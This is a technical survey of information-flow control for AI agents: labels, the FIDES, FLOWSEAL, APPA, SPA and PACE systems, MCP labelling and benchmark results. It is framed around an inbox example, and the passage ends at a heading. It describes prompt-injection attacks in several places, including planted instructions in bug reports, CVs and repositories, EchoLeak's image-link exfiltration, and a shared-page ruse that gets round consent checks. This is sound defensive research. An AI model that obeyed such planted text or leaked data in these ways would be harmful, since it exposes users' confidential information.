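The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this approach to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. Denning gave every piece of information in a program a security class and arranged the classes in an order called a lattice. Information could flow only to a class at least as restrictive as its own. TaintDroid later applied taint tracking to Android phones. It tagged private data such as the phone's location, followed the tags as apps copied and processed the data, and reported when tagged data left the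 phone. Data is harder to track through agents than through apps because the step that turns incoming data into outgoing text happens inside a model.

### Labels and how they combine

A label records both the data's confidentiality, meaning who may observe it, and its integrity, meaning which sources influenced it (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026).

The simplest confidentiality labels are public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H. The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the left side to the right. Public data may go into a secret document, but secret data may not go into a public one. Costa and colleagues also use a finer kind of label, the set of people permitted to read the data. Removing a reader makes such a label stricter, so for two reader sets

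S₁ ⊑ S₂ exactly when S₂ ⊆ S₁

When an agent combines data with different labels, the result gets their join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the originals. If the labels are sets of permitted readers, the join is their intersection, because a person may read the combined data only if they may read every part.

Microsoft works this out for Alex's inbox. Priya's message has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply drawn from both has the label

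{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in this set, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied him in, the calculation would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send him the reply. The agent also may not send Priya a reply drawn from both messages, even though she wrote the sales figures, because it might contain something that Marco told only Alex.

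The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. A finer label is the set of people who could have written the data. These sets are joined by union, because anyone who contributed to a part may have influenced the whole, so the label for the two messages together is {Priya} ∪ {Marco} = {Priya, Marco}. As an agent reads more, the set of possible writers grows, while the set of permitted readers shrinks.

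*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, relates confidentiality and integrity to two classic security models. In Bell and LaPadula's model, sensitive data must not flow to destinations that are not authorised to receive them. In Biba's model, low-integrity data must not influence actions that need more trustworthy input.

A full label is a pair, and the join works on each half separately. The least restrictive pair is (T, L), trusted and public, and the most restrictive is (U, H), untrusted and secret. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page, labelled (U, L), and a confidential company database, labelled (T, H). Its context is then labelled (U, H), a label that neither source had. The agent now meets two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta, and a policy can prevent the third by blocking public posts.

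### The agent loop with labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. In its basic form it keeps one label for the whole conversation, the context label, and works as follows:

1. FIDES gives the developer's instructions and the user's request the label (T, L), so the context starts as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns data, the result gets a label. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, such as the subject and body of an email.
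3. FIDES adds the result to the conversation and raises the context label to the join of its old value and the result's label.
4. The application sends the conversation to the model. Whatever the model produces gets the label of everything it has just read.
5. If the model produces a tool call, the call and each of its arguments inherit that label. A policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, checks the labels against the policy for that tool.
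6. If the call passes, the application runs it and the cycle returns to step 2. If it fails, the application stops it and can tell the model so, which lets the agent try something else.

The label in step 2 has to cover everything that could have affected the result. For a call to tool *f* with *n* arguments, the formula is

ℓ(result) = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₘ)

where ℓ_f is the label of the call, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments, and τ(x₁) to τ(xₘ) are the labels of all the stored data that the tool may read. Any stored data that the tool may change get the same label.

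For Alex's inbox, with reader and writer sets and leaving out the developer's instructions, the context label changes like this:

| Event | Permitted readers | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Alex types his request | Anyone | Alex |
| The agent reads Priya's message | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya |
| The agent reads Marco's message | Alex | Alex, Priya, Marco |
| The model drafts a reply to Marco | Alex | Alex, Priya, Marco |

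The policy engine then blocks the reply because Marco isn't a permitted reader. It doesn't inspect the text, so it catches the reworded leak as reliably as the copied one.

The rule for stored data also catches the delayed leak. The note about the quarter gets the label {Alex} when the agent saves it, and the label returns to the context when the agent loads the note a week later. This works only if the memory store keeps each note's label.

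It is less certain that the engine would stop the change to the meeting. The new date also carries the label {Alex}, so the engine would stop the change if the calendar's policy treated it as a message to everyone invited. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues gave the rescheduling tool a policy that checks whether the context is trusted, not who will see the new date.

An auditor could also compute the labels after a run, even if nobody enforced a policy at the time, because each label depends only on what entered the conversation earlier. The auditor would need a complete trace and the original reader sets. A message that fails the check is only a possible disclosure, since the agent may have read Priya's figures and then written to Marco only about Thursday's meeting.

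### Why the model's output gets every label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value separately. If a program keeps Marco's question in one variable and Priya's figure in another, a message built only from Marco's question doesn't need the label on Priya's figure.

Any part of a model's input may affect any part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the model handles its context as one stream of tokens that may mix several sources, which makes it hard to decide which parts to label separately. Costa and colleagues cautiously assume that everything in the context influenced everything in the output. Their method therefore never leaves out a source the model used, but it often includes sources that had no effect.

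An agent that has read both messages can't even confirm Thursday's meeting to Marco without Alex's approval. If it had answered Marco before opening Priya's message, the context would still have had the readers {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without approval. Over a long run, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this can end in "label explosion", where every piece of data carries the labels of all the rest, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The full version of FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some results in variables that the main model doesn't see.

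A developer could instead ask a model to judge which data influenced an action. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of the main approaches, alongside variables and running the model several times. Asking a model is more flexible than the cautious rule, but the result then depends on a model's judgement, which labels were meant to avoid.

### What the two policies achieve

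FIDES has two basic policies. The first covers consequential actions, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. It allows a call only if the join of the labels on the call and its arguments is trusted:

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, anything)

The second policy covers confidentiality. If S is the set of people permitted to read the data in a message, and R is the set of people who will receive it, the policy allows the message only if R ⊆ S. R might be the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat.

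A developer can use either policy alone, require both, or accept a call that passes either one. For a call that sends data, the choice leads to these outcomes:

| Context | Recipients | Trusted context only | Permitted readers only | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Permitted | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | Not permitted | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
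| Untrusted | Permitted | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | Not permitted | Block | Block | Block | Block |

If the permitted-readers policy is the only one in force, planted text can still steer the agent. An attacker could make it delete Alex's files or send a misleading message to someone allowed to read everything in it. But the attacker could not get the sales figures to anyone outside the reader set. Costa and colleagues describe this as limiting the effect of an attack without preventing it.

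The trusted-context policy prevents planted text from triggering an action, but on its own it lets an agent that has read only trusted material send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues call this a form of robust declassification. Declassification is the deliberate release of data to readers whom its label excludes, and it is robust if an attacker can't cause it. They argue that one can assume the release was intended because nobody outside influenced a decision made in a trusted context.

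Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection and blocks the most work. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required both for only one tool, which adds people to a calendar event, and accepted either for email and chat messages. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its chat service, also accepts either. It allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise it fetches the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them are permitted readers. If some aren't, it prompts the user for approval and identifies the people who would gain access.

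The "either" policy is weak against ordinary mistakes. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread its user's intentions even when all the data are trusted. Suppose Alex's company labels all mail from colleagues as trusted. The context then stays trusted after the agent has read both messages, so the policy lets it send Marco the sales figures without asking anyone. Checking the reader sets would have caught the leak, but the policy skips that check when the context is trusted.

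Robust declassification also does not require the person giving the order to have the authority to release the data. Alex is not authorised to release the sales figures, but in a trusted context the policy would still let his agent send them to Marco if Alex asked. To prevent this, a company has to restrict its confidential data to permitted readers, whatever the user says.

Both policies apply to tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its user as harmless and don't check it, though they say a developer can add a check there. EchoLeak is a reason to add one, because the data left through the address of an image in Copilot's answer. Microsoft suggests treating any link that loads from an unapproved site as a public channel. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also blocked messages that contained a link from an untrusted source unless the context was trusted, even if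 every recipient was allowed to read the text.

### Checks that don't depend on the model noticing

The policy engine runs before every tool call, so the model doesn't have to recognise that a privacy question has come up. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that matters. It starts from an earlier defence that instructs the model to verify a person's identity and obtain consent whenever someone requests information, then devises attacks that don't look like requests for information and contain no planted commands.

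In one attack, a man's ex-wife tries to learn his mental health diagnosis from another person's agent. She creates a shared page and asks the agent to add its professional notes in a section marked for them. The agent treats this as ordinary collaboration and writes about his health on the page without starting the consent procedure. Against the earlier defence, three attacks of this kind obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks it was designed to resist.

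FLOWSEAL labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from, not on whether the model considers it sensitive. A program outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. The system cut leakage in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. FLOWSEAL scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

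FLOWSEAL is somewhat less restrictive than FIDES because it uses a second model to help decide whether outgoing text can be released. This model compares the text with the protected records but has no access to the conversation. In Alex's case, such a model could let through a reply that mentions only Thursday's meeting. However, the decision no longer depends on labels alone, and the model could fail to recognise a reworded figure.

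### Labels in products in 2026

Labels can work outside a laboratory only if the software that supplies the data provides them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools, such as mailbox search, and a client calls them on the agent's behalf. MCP has no agreed format for security labels. Microsoft's prototypes put them in `_meta`, a general field for extra information in both calls and results. Clients that don't support the labels can still use the tools.

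A label in this field can apply to a whole call or to one part of it. In Microsoft's example of a message to a Teams channel, the call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, but the message text is labelled trusted, with two named readers. A server can publish the policy for each of its tools in the same field.

MCP does have an older set of hints that let a server state whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. Microsoft proposes deriving rough policies from these hints. For example, a client could let a read-only tool contact the outside world only when every argument is public.

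The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns against relying on hints for security. A server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete the user's files, so clients must distrust hints from untrusted servers. Many servers provide no hints. Under the standard, clients should assume the worst when hints are missing, but they vary in how strictly they do so. As of March 2026, five proposals for new hints were open, including a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity hints.

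**GitHub's server.** GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the client asks for them. This part of the server grew quickly. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for a version published on May 18, lists four labelling functions, and the current documentation on pkg.go.dev lists 17. Some of the rules show how much a labeller has to know about a service:

- Files in a public repository are untrusted, because anyone can propose changes to them. Files in a private one are trusted, because only collaborators can change them.
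- A release from a public repository is public, but a result that includes an unpublished draft is private.
- The list of a repository's collaborators is always private, even if the code is public.
- Logs of automated jobs are untrusted, because they repeat text from outside sources.

Search results that cover several repositories get one joined label, which is private if any of the repositories is private. According to the documentation, this is because the items enter the agent's context together, and the agent could then copy them all anywhere. Labelling one item "public" separately would wrongly suggest that the agent could safely release it after reading it alongside private data.

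**Copilot CLI.** GitHub's MCP server only attaches the labels, so a client has to enforce them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental setting that does this. It keeps a context label, updates it after each tool result and applies fixed policies to selected tools from GitHub's server. The setting doesn't cover other MCP servers, so a developer who also connects the agent to a mailbox gets no protection for the mail.

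**Agent Framework.** Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation says that only the Python version supports FIDES so far. Developers label the data that each tool returns and restrict the tools that send or change data. One setting stops a tool from running in an untrusted context, and another sets the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts.

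Microsoft demonstrates information-flow control with an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker's report tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The framework labels the report untrusted and public, and lets the agent read it. If the model follows the planted instructions, the framework also lets the agent read the file, but then labels the context private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person whether to allow it.

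The framework has three levels of confidentiality: public, private, and a top level for personal data and passwords. These levels can keep Alex's mail from reaching the public, but they can't distinguish between colleagues. Priya's and Marco's messages would both be private, so a mail tool that accepts private data would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. Preventing this requires a label that specifies who may read the data.

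Two other documented features could help an auditor. The framework can log each call that it blocked or sent for approval, and a developer can turn off enforcement while the framework continues to compute labels. Microsoft recommends such a dry run to see what the policies would block before enforcing them.

A **gateway** is a program between client and server that can add labels when the server provides none. Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that supports selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which give agents access to mail and Teams. To add another server, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy.

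*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, reduces this work by labelling tools instead of data. Its gateway, SAMOS, labels each tool by the confidentiality, high or low, of the data it reads and writes, and keeps one level for the session. The thesis shows how SAMOS would stop a known attack in which text planted in a public GitHub repository made an agent copy data from a private one. Once the session has read public data, SAMOS blocks it from reading the private repository.

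That also blocks a harmless task that needs both repositories. Labelling tools is also difficult when one tool can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report each file's level or splitting the tool in two.

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on a repository, the gateway instead removes any item whose integrity is below a chosen minimum before it reaches the model, and logs the removal. Integrity depends on the author's relationship to the repository and on whether someone has accepted the content into the main version. The removed text can't taint the context, so the agent keeps more freedom to act, but it may miss a genuine bug report from a stranger. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a matching rule for confidentiality, under which an agent may write only to places that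 have all of its own secrecy tags.

| System | Confidentiality labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Public or private, one per result | Data on GitHub, without enforcement |
| Copilot CLI setting | Public or private | Selected tools from GitHub's server |
| Agent Framework | Three levels | Tools that the developer has labelled, Python only |
| Microsoft's gateway | Can name readers | Selected Work IQ tools |
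| SAMOS | High or low, one set per tool | Tools that someone has annotated by hand |

Of these, only Microsoft's gateway suits Alex's inbox, where Priya may read the figures and Marco may not.

### Wrong and missing labels

A policy engine can apply its rules perfectly and still allow a leak if a label is wrong. A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work for its guarantees to hold. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, it includes the hardware, the operating system kernel, a firewall, the gateway and a program that passes requests to the model. Any system that uses labels must also trust whoever assigns them.

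Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients. They acknowledge that others may have received it since. In that case the label is too strict, so the agent requests unnecessary approvals but leaks nothing. Priya's message to Alex is labelled with the readers {Alex, Priya}, although the whole finance team may know the figures, so the agent would have to ask before replying to anyone else in finance. The label would also continue to exclude Marco after the company published its results, unless somebody updated it.

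The same method can produce a label that is too loose, because it records whom Priya wrote to rather than whom the company allows to see the information. If she accidentally copies Marco in on the figures, the label makes him a permitted reader, and the agent may discuss them with him. Integrity labels based on the sender have a similar weakness, since they depend on mail servers rejecting forged addresses.

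Pasted text loses its label, because FIDES normally treats whatever the user types as trusted and public. If Alex copies Priya's paragraph into his request, the figures enter the context with no restriction on who may read them. If he pastes in a stranger's email, it becomes trusted, along with any instructions hidden in it. Costa and colleagues allow other labels for user messages, but someone would have to notice that the text came from elsewhere. The same problem arises in private repositories, where a collaborator may paste a customer's email into a file that GitHub's server then labels as trusted.

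People can also disagree about the right label. Microsoft's account of GitHub's server treats issues (bug reports and requests) from private repositories as trusted. The server's own documentation treats all issues as untrusted, because an attacker can control their contents. An instruction planted in a private issue could trigger consequential actions under the first rule but not under the second.

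When a label is missing, the outcome depends on the default. In May 2026, Microsoft said that Agent Framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. According to the current documentation, the default is untrusted and public, so a tool that a developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open". That is true for integrity, because the agent can't use the tool's data to drive a protected action, but the default fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads the payroll, the framework treats the salaries as public and lets the agent post them anywhere that accepts untrusted data. A developer can change the default to private.

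The delayed leak could get through if nobody has labelled the tool that loads notes from memory. Alex's agent could then load its note about the quarter in a new session without adding any restriction to the context. The first session had the correct label, but the memory store lost it.

Some systems change labels automatically. Costa and colleagues say a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted once a filter has found no planted instructions in it, but warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantees. The email in the EchoLeak attack passed Microsoft's filter, so this kind of upgrade would have labelled the attacker's text as trusted, the same as Alex's own request.

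Tests of these systems usually start with accurate labels. The *AgentDojo* benchmark has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses. With these labels and the policies switched on, no attack violated the policies. However, a company has to assign its labels without knowing which fields an attacker will write to.

The formula for labelling a tool's result assumes that someone knows which data the tool can read and change. That is realistic for a tool that looks up one calendar entry, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands may read any file on the computer, so a safe label for its result has to include every file's restrictions. The policy for such a tool also depends on knowing where it can send data, and the documentation can be wrong about that, as it was for Copilot's code sandbox.

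## Over-tainting and the controlled release of data

Over-tainting occurs when labels restrict an agent's output more than its content requires. Alex's agent, for instance, can't confirm Thursday's meeting to Marco once it has read Priya's message, even though the reply would contain nothing from it. Untrusted data causes a similar problem, since an agent that reads one email from a stranger may be unable to pay a bill for the rest of the run.

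In tests without attacks, Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 84% of AgentDojo's tasks on average across the four environments. When they added labels and enforced their policies, it completed 42%. Most ways of recovering the lost work release data that strict labels would block, so an auditor has to check each release as well as the labels.

### Hiding data from the planning model

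FIDES keeps restricted data out of the conversation, so that the model choosing the tool calls (the planning model) sees only a name for the data:

1. A tool returns a result, and FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and puts the variable's name in the conversation instead. The context label doesn't change.
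3. The model can use that name as an argument in a later tool call.
4. The application replaces the name with the stored data, and the policy engine checks the data's own label before the call runs.
5. If the model has to read the data, it can open the variable, and the context then takes on the data's label.

An agent that keeps emails in variables can forward three of them to a colleague without their contents entering the planning model's context, so instructions planted in the emails can't change the recipient. Alex's agent could open Marco's message and leave Priya's in a variable. The context's permitted readers would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to Marco to confirm Thursday's meeting. If the model inserted Priya's message into the reply by name, the reply's label would shrink to {Alex}, and a permitted-readers policy would block it. But the agent couldn't then answer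 Priya in the same conversation, because she isn't a permitted reader of Marco's message.

Hiding works best when the agent can choose its steps without reading the data. Costa and colleagues report that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks require the planning model to read the data, compared with over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Alex's errand requires it because the agent must read the questions before it can answer them.

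The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES therefore recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the policies. Its lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4o often confused the names of variables or opened them unnecessarily. It did worst in travel, where the policies hadn't obstructed the ordinary agent.

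Only the policy checks stopped every attack. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which hides data in variables but whose model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected the runs and did not regard them as real successes.

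These scores also provide little evidence of how FIDES handles confidential data such as Priya's figures. In the tests, FIDES hid fields only when they were untrusted, never because they were confidential.

An agent may also act on only the part of the data it can see. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so it decided from the amounts that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

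An auditor can check whether the contents of each variable stayed hidden from the planning model by searching the model's recorded inputs for them. If the contents appear before an entry showing that the model opened the variable, the hiding failed.

### Typed answers from a quarantined model

When the planning model needs one fact about hidden data, it can query a quarantined model, a separate model that has no tools and receives only the query and the data. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023. If the answer is free text, such as a summary, FIDES stores it in another variable with the labels of the data it came from.

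FIDES can also restrict the answer to a type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Software forces the quarantined model's output to fit. The type becomes part of the label, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no for an action that untrusted text is never allowed to trigger, because a yes or no is unlikely to carry a working instruction.

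Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model never reads the emails. It has the quarantined model check them for a request and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer may still be false, because a planted instruction can make the quarantined model report that there is no meeting request or return an empty summary. A type limits the amount of information but not its sensitivity. "Did sales reach the forecast?" is a yes-or-no question, and Marco would learn from the answer exactly what he could infer from the moved meeting. An auditor therefore needs a record of every question, its permitted answers, the label of the data behind it and where the answer went. Costa and colleagues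 left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the FIDES scores don't show how well typed answers work.

### Labels only for the inputs that mattered

Another remedy, which Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, is to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If only Marco's message influenced the reply about Thursday, the new reply gets the label {Alex, Marco}, and the agent may send it.

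The looser label is credible because the model generates the reply a second time without Priya's figures in its input. An auditor can confirm this from a log of that query. A little information could still leak through the choice of which messages to leave out, because that choice depended on all of them.

In more than 85% of cases, the two versions of the method that Siddiqui and colleagues tested did better than asking a model to predict the right label. However, the method needs many extra model calls, which Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, put at 16 to 64 for each response with four to six levels of label.

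Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence inside the model instead. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, developed at Columbia University, considers small random changes to the embeddings of one stretch of input, and calculates how much an observer could learn about those changes from the model's next token. The score for a stretch *T* is

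GIF(*T*) = ½ × Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the size of the random changes (their variance) and each λᵢ measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a change in one direction. If the probabilities don't respond in any direction, the score is zero.

In one of their examples, a recruitment agent must recommend only candidates with five years' experience. One applicant has only two but has hidden an instruction in his CV to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The planted instruction scores 82 bits, the hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16. In another example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that names a neighbour but omits his address. The address scores zero, so a system using GIF could leave the address's label off the comment.

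Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the true flow of information never exceeds the score by more than an error that becomes negligible as τ shrinks. This result, which they call local soundness, covers only tiny changes to the text the agent read. Changing "12% below forecast" to "12% above" is a larger change, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent would have written the same reply to Marco if sales had been good. The proof also doesn't establish how much influence is too much. In their full system, another model reviews the highest-scoring passages and decides whether to allow the action.

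The scores worked better for detecting planted instructions than for detecting private data. Štorek and colleagues tested whether the 50 highest-scoring tokens could separate runs with a violation from runs without one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the averages across six open models were 0.91 and 0.92 on two benchmarks of planted instructions, but 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks. They also assumed that someone had already marked the private tokens.

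Because the calculation needs access to a model's internals, Štorek and colleagues also computed the scores on a model with 0.6 billion parameters for runs by an open model 200 times its size, and detection hardly changed. This would let an auditor analyse a trace without the original model, but they tested it only on planted instructions, and the proof doesn't apply when the scores come from a different model.

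### Asking the user

An agent can also ask its user for approval before taking a restricted action. If it asks about every action, people develop approval fatigue and approve requests by habit without reading them. Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS to ask only when the labels conflict with the policy. In their example, a user tells the agent to find a recipe and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list comes from an untrusted website, but the user plainly wants the purchase, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

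To avoid unnecessary questions, RTBAS first estimates which parts of the conversation the next step needs and masks the rest. Either a second model makes this estimate, or a small neural network makes it from attention scores, which indicate how strongly each output token depends on each input token. Because the agent then works without the masked text, a wrong estimate is more likely to withhold a fact from the agent than to cause a leak.

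RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies, with a loss of less than 2% of tasks completed under attack. In a separate test of accidental leaks, its requests for confirmation matched those of an ideal system in all but one task. However, its attention scores separate relevant from irrelevant text imperfectly. Irrelevant data typically scored below 0.2, but so did 44% of the scores for data that Claude's tool calls depended on. When Štorek and colleagues rebuilt the attention method and ran it on their privacy benchmark, it scored 0.57, little better than chance.

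Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count the approvals directly. They extended FIDES into Prudentia, an agent that takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
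|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks about every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks when a policy fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, while completing about the same share of tasks. The study had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that someone would grant it, so the figures measure how often an agent would interrupt its user but not how carefully the user would read each request.

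Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by having the user approve data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, which relabels it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten without further approval. The endorsement also covers any instruction hidden in the email that the user overlooks.

Endorsement can also lead to an unauthorised disclosure. Kolluri and colleagues gave Prudentia no equivalent way to relabel confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. But Prudentia keeps the FIDES policy that allows a message to be sent from a trusted context even if its recipients are not permitted to read the data. If Alex endorsed both emails to save time, the agent could send Marco the sales figures without asking Alex again.

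An auditor should not treat a logged approval as permission for everything that followed it. The record has to show what the user saw, and whether they approved sending a message to a named person or only confirmed that an email was trustworthy.

### Branches and one-time permissions

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) note that an over-tainted agent can't clear a block by reading more data, because reading can only tighten its labels. When their system refuses a call, it lists for the agent the approved remedies that would allow the call.

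One remedy is for the agent to read the risky data in a branch, a temporary copy of its conversation, and return only a short answer in a format fixed beforehand. The answer can contain numbers within set limits and items from a fixed list, but not free text. APPA then discards the branch, and the main conversation never takes on the data's label. For example, a support agent can read a public bug report in a branch and return only the ticket number, the severity and the affected component.

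Branches would suit Alex's inbox well. The agent could read and answer Marco's message in one branch and Priya's in another, and neither reply would carry the other message's label. It would have to branch before reading either message, because a branch inherits the label of the conversation it came from. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions, such as sending an email. As with the quarantined model, planted text in a branch can produce a false answer in the right format, and whoever configures APPA has to decide whether to trust such answers.

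Another remedy is a one-time permission from a person, a fixed rule or another model. It applies to one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so approving one message to Marco wouldn't permit a second. An auditor can therefore check that every message sent despite its label has a matching permission in APPA's log. The auditor still has to judge whether the permission was right, particularly if a model granted it.

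Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents using APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the prompt, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Attacks on one of the benchmarks succeeded in 40% to 69% of runs when agents had no defence and prompts encouraged them to obey planted text. Much of the completed work depended on APPA's remedies. On a benchmark of corporate tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with APPA, 56.5% with APPA but no branches, and 35% when APPA stopped suggesting remedies.

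If the 1,320 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts repeat only 44 task designs, and zero successes in 44 attempts would only put the rate below about 7%. Neither figure covers attacks outside the benchmarks.

### Checking a whole plan

*SPA* avoids over-tainting the planning model by having it write the complete plan before any tool runs. Software tracks the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a policy. The model never sees the tools' results and can't revise the plan. Stored data keep their labels, which is necessary to catch the delayed leak, and in later sessions the model sees only a description of the data.

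SPA also applies labels to decisions. If a plan moves the hiring meeting only when sales miss the forecast, the calendar change gets the same label as the sales figures. The system can therefore catch the leak that would let someone infer the missed forecast from the moved meeting, provided the calendar's policy excludes those figures.

The drawback is that SPA has to assign labels before it reads anything, so it labels data by the tool that returns it. All mail from one tool gets the same label, whether Priya or Marco sent it. If that label is strict enough to protect the sales figures, SPA will also reject a plan to answer Marco about Thursday.

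In tests with GPT-5.4 nano, turning on the label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of all plans, mostly because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted input. The attack success rate was already 0.4% without the checks and fell to zero with them, so nearly all the protection in this test came from fixing the plan in advance. The design helps auditors because anyone with the plan, the labels and the policies can repeat the check without running a model.

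### Checking each call against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs. One check looks for a recorded path from secret or untrusted data to a harmful effect, and proposes the least disruptive way to break it, usually by blocking the call. The other compares the call's recipient and other effects with permissions derived from the user's request. *PACE* also keeps an append-only record and issues a certificate for each check, which a separate program can verify without rerunning the agent.

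PACE reduces over-tainting by linking an argument to earlier data only when it can match the two. It recognises exact copies and a fixed set of encodings, but not paraphrases, translations or data split into pieces. It would therefore record a path back to Priya's message for the copied leak from Alex's inbox, but probably not for the reworded one. Without that path, the certificate would still be valid but would include nothing about Priya's figures.

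Li and colleagues also distinguish the version they proved secure from the version they tested. If the permissions allow it, the tested version can restore a call that the path check has blocked, so it loses the guarantee about paths. An auditor has to find out which version a company runs before relying on its certificates.

The tested version interfered little with ordinary work across the full benchmarks, where its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. On a smaller set of cases from one benchmark, though, the completion rate halved, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

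### Newer models and adaptive attackers

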